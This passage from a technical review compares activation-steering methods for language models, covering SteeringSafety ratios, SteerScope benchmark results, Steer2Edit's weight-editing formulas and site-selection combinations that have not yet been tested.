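Dividing effectiveness by entanglement gives one ratio for each method, target and model:

| Target and model | ACE | DIM | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Gemma | 5.96 | – | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
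| Refusal, Llama | 7.91 | 6.70 | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Refusal, Qwen | 9.68 | 4.62 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Hallucination, Gemma | −0.96 | −0.66 | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 1.20 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Bias, Gemma | 2.00 | 5.22 | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
| Bias, Llama | 4.19 | 5.61 | 4.26 | 2.13 | 1.42 |
| Bias, Qwen | 2.15 | 6.88 | −0.05 | 5.31 | 8.37 |

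The first three methods all use a difference in means, but their results for refusal differ widely. Contrastive activation addition differs from the other two in its prompts, tokens and rule, so we can't tell from the ratios which of these causes the gap. ACE and DIM are more alike. ACE has the higher ratio for refusal on Llama and Qwen, while DIM has the higher ratio for bias on all three models.

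A weak edit can get a high ratio if its side effects are small. An edit that closes 8 per cent of the gap with side effects of 1 per cent gets a ratio of 8, while one that closes half the gap with side effects of 10 per cent gets 5. This matters for bias, where every method closed less than 20 per cent of the gap. For refusal, ACE and DIM closed more than half the gap on Llama and Qwen.

In SteeringSafety, side effects were largest on social behaviour, such as sycophancy, where one score fell by 76 per cent. Steering against hallucination moved political answers up to 28 per cent to the left in one model and 25 per cent to the right in another. Reasoning scores hardly changed, with an average entanglement below 2 per cent, but Bao and colleagues found that constant steering nearly destroyed arithmetic performance. The two findings are compatible because SteeringSafety's main results exclude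 edits that change ordinary next-token probabilities too much, and its reasoning tests are mostly multiple-choice.

Siu and colleagues also replaced this filter with the gate from conditional activation steering. For refusal, gated edits were as effective as unfiltered ones, and their side effects were close to those of filtered edits. The gate worked badly for bias. The bias questions resemble the ordinary prompts used to calibrate the gate, so it opened too often.

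### SteerScope: 23 methods and eleven side effects

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use SteerScope to compare 23 trained and untrained methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 9B. They use the 500 AxBench concepts with new training data that pairs each wanted reply with an ordinary reply to the same instruction. They test every method that has an adjustable strength over a range of strengths.

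The researchers assess side effects with eleven measures, including fluency, relevance to the instruction, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and compliance with harmful requests. They divide each loss by the range of its measure and average the results, so a combined side effect of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the range.

The next table shows how much selected methods raised the overall score above the unsteered model's, for English instructions and 50 concepts:

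| Method | Sites | Loss | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSR | all layers | squared error | 0.947 | 1.180 |
| LoReFT, a form of ReFT | four layers, ten prompt tokens | language-modelling | 0.877 | 0.917 |
| Prompting | – | – | 0.844 | 1.028 |
| RePS | layer 20 | preference | 0.633 | 0.879 |
| FLAS | layer 20 | language-modelling, diversity | 0.615 | 0.854 |
| HyperSteer | layer 20 | language-modelling | 0.584 | 0.913 |
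| ReFT-r1 | layer 20 | language-modelling, sparsity | 0.449 | 0.576 |
| Trained vector | layer 20 | language-modelling | 0.359 | 0.057 |
| PSR | layer 20 | squared error | 0.321 | 0.935 |
| Difference in means | layer 20 | none | 0.219 | 0.346 |
| Linear probe | layer 20 | cross-entropy | 0.086 | 0.212 |
| First principal component | layer 20 | none | 0.082 | 0.096 |
| SAE feature | layer 20 | none | 0.074 | 0.079 |
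| Difference in means, shuffled labels | layer 20 | none | −0.006 | 0.027 |

Methods that train the edit generally do better than methods that compute it from averages or take it from an SAE, and they have fewer side effects for the same increase in the target concept. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training gives feedback about the text, whereas averages don't constrain how the edit affects it.

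The exception is the vector trained with the language-modelling loss, which gained only 0.057 on Gemma-2-9B. Heyman and Vandeputte scored 0.633 with a vector trained with that loss alone, at the same layer of the same model. SteerScope also trained its vector on the ordinary replies, which don't show the concept, and made 3 passes through the data, compared with 18 for RePS. The vector's large gap to RePS is therefore weak evidence about preference losses.

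The two PSR rows are a better test of sites because they use the same loss. Editing all layers instead of one adds 0.63 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.25 on Gemma-2-9B. Heyman and Vandeputte had found gains of 0.50 and 0.22 with other training data, so a second group has now confirmed that editing all layers helps and that the size of the gain depends on the model.

FLAS does worse than prompting on SteerScope, although it beat prompting on AxBench. This is likely because it was trained on only 500 concepts for SteerScope, while Jin and colleagues used 16,000. In their tests, FLAS also did worse than prompting when they trained it on 500 concepts.

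Every activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. At its chosen strength, PSR at all layers raised the concept rating by 1.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.30 on Gemma-2-9B, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Lower relevance accounted for much of the side effects. On English instructions, Gemma-2-2B's relevance rating, which runs from 0 to 2, fell by 0.48 with PSR and by 0.11 with prompting.

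To check whether weighting the eleven measures equally caused this result, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8 per cent of them, no other method beat prompting on both criteria at once. With weights concentrated on a few measures, the figure fell to 89 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and 92 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. But prompting offers only one strength of expression, so someone who needs the concept expressed more strongly can use PSR and accept the trade-off.

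Most steering methods do worse against prompting in languages other than English. The researchers used the same vectors and strengths as in English but gave the instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting kept all of its English gain, PSR at all layers kept 92 per cent, RePS 57 per cent and the difference in means 46 per cent. The concept usually appeared as strongly as in English, but relevance and fluency fell further.

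SteerScope can't rank site criteria, because it fixes layer 20 for every method that acts at one site. It also omits vectors that act on four prompt tokens, and gated edits such as DSAS. Gates are meant to reduce side effects, so its comparison with prompting may not extend to gated edits. LoReFT is the nearest substitute for the omitted methods, since it edits only the first five and last five prompt tokens, and it has the second-highest gain on Gemma-2-2B. But it also edits four layers and uses a more flexible rule, so the gain may not come from its choice of tokens.

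### Similar directions at different sites

Evidence about how to choose a site comes from smaller studies. *COMPASS* reports one that uses differences in means as steering vectors to try to make a model solve mathematics problems correctly. Steering the heads where probes best detect correctness, as in ITI, lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 53.8 to 30.6 per cent in Qwen3-4B. COMPASS instead picks the heads whose contribution most shifts the next-token logits, and steering those improved accuracy across several short-answer benchmarks in three models.

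Steer2Edit spreads the edit over many components and gives each one its own strength. Sun, Yan and colleagues compute a difference in means v for the attention output and the MLP output of every layer. For each head or neuron in that layer, with output weights W and average input μ, they compute the score

g = cos(v, Wμ)

which is positive if the component usually pushes the activation along v and negative if it usually pushes the other way. The weight change is

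ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ, with k̂ = Wᵀv / ‖Wᵀv‖

where v̂ is v scaled to length one. For an input h, the change adds λ(k̂·h) along v̂, and k̂·h is proportional to what the component already writes along v for that input. The edit therefore amplifies an existing contribution, and does nothing on inputs where the component writes nothing in that direction.

The score also sets the strength λ:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρκ, 0) / (ρ(1 − κ))

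ρ limits the total edit, and κ controls how many components stay unchanged. With ρ = 0.5 and κ = 0.4, components with a score between −0.2 and 0.2 are not edited. A score of 0.5 gives λ = 1, and a score of −0.35 gives λ = −0.5, which weakens a component that works against the behaviour. The formula exactly solves an optimisation problem that rewards alignment and penalises large or widespread edits. It needs no gradients through the model, and the objective includes no measure of the text.

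Sun, Yan and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on refusing jailbreak attacks, preferring true answers and shortening chains of reasoning, with two models for each task. At equal performance on unrelated benchmarks, it beat the best of three activation-steering methods by an average of 17.2, 9.8 and 12.2 per cent respectively. The most relevant of these adds a vector to every attention and MLP output at one common strength, so it differs from Steer2Edit mainly in how it distributes the edit. The other two were contrastive activation addition and ODESteer, which follows the gradient of a trained function in several steps. Both acted at a fixed layer a third of the way through the model, while Steer2Edit's limits were tuned on a validation set, so part of its lead may come from better tuning. On Mistral-7B, contrastive activation addition did about as well as Steer2Edit at refusing attacks.

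The useful components also differed between tasks. The best edits for refusal and truthfulness changed a small number of attention heads, while the best edits for shorter reasoning changed many MLP neurons across many layers. Methods limited to attention heads, such as ITI and GCM, would miss most of these neurons.

### Combinations without a test

None of the methods in the table steers causally chosen heads with a vector trained on a preference loss. Two experiments come close. GCM used ReFT vectors at causally chosen heads, and Wang and Veitch trained edits with a preference loss at heads chosen by probes or at random. In both, the choice of heads mattered less than for difference-in-means vectors, so training may partly compensate for a poor choice.

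The combination would still be natural, because a simple preference loss falls as the log-probability difference that GCM uses to rank heads rises. Attribution patching therefore already computes the gradient that a vector trained on this loss would follow. However, its score also depends on a recorded difference, which suits a difference-in-means vector but not a trained one. For a trained vector, heads would be ranked by the length of the gradient, which limits how much a small edit of a given size can reduce the loss.

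Suppose the gradient is (0, 4) at one head and (1, 0) at another, and the recorded difference is (2, 0) at both. Attribution patching scores the heads 0 and 2, so it ranks the second head higher. With α = 1, a trained vector of length one could gain 4 at the first head but only 1 at the second. Real gradients vary between prompts, so a test would have to average the gradients across prompts before taking the length.

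Another gap is the use of SAE directions at sites learned through training. Ye and colleagues chose the layer for SAE features by search, Eshraghi and colleagues chose the tokens at random, and the study of endogenous resistance moved directions from layer 50 to layer 33. One could use the multipliers from activation scaling to train only the strength of a fixed decoder vector at each site, with a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. This test would also show whether a decoder vector from one layer has a different effect at another.

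Site scores based on recorded activations, such as those of Nguyen and colleagues and Tallini and colleagues, have also not been tested with trained vectors. TopoSteer measures the spread of the differences that its steering vector averages, so there is little reason to expect its score to predict where a vector from another source works. LocUS is more likely to do so, because it scores a head's output rather than how well the examples agree. PSR has versions for one layer and for all layers but none for a selected few, even though going from one layer to all produced some of the largest gains on AxBench and SteerScope.

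Other papers may have tested some of these combinations. Yang and colleagues catalogue 33 steering methods under ten properties, but how a method chooses its sites is not one of them. Their benchmark doesn't compare ways of choosing sites either. It includes AUSteer, which selects single units and multiplies them, but AUSteer produced no gain on either model, perhaps because multiplication can't add a concept that is absent. The benchmark leaves out GCM, LocUS and TopoSteer, so we can't yet tell from a shared benchmark whether a difference in means at well-chosen sites performs nearly as well as a trained vector at a fixed layer.
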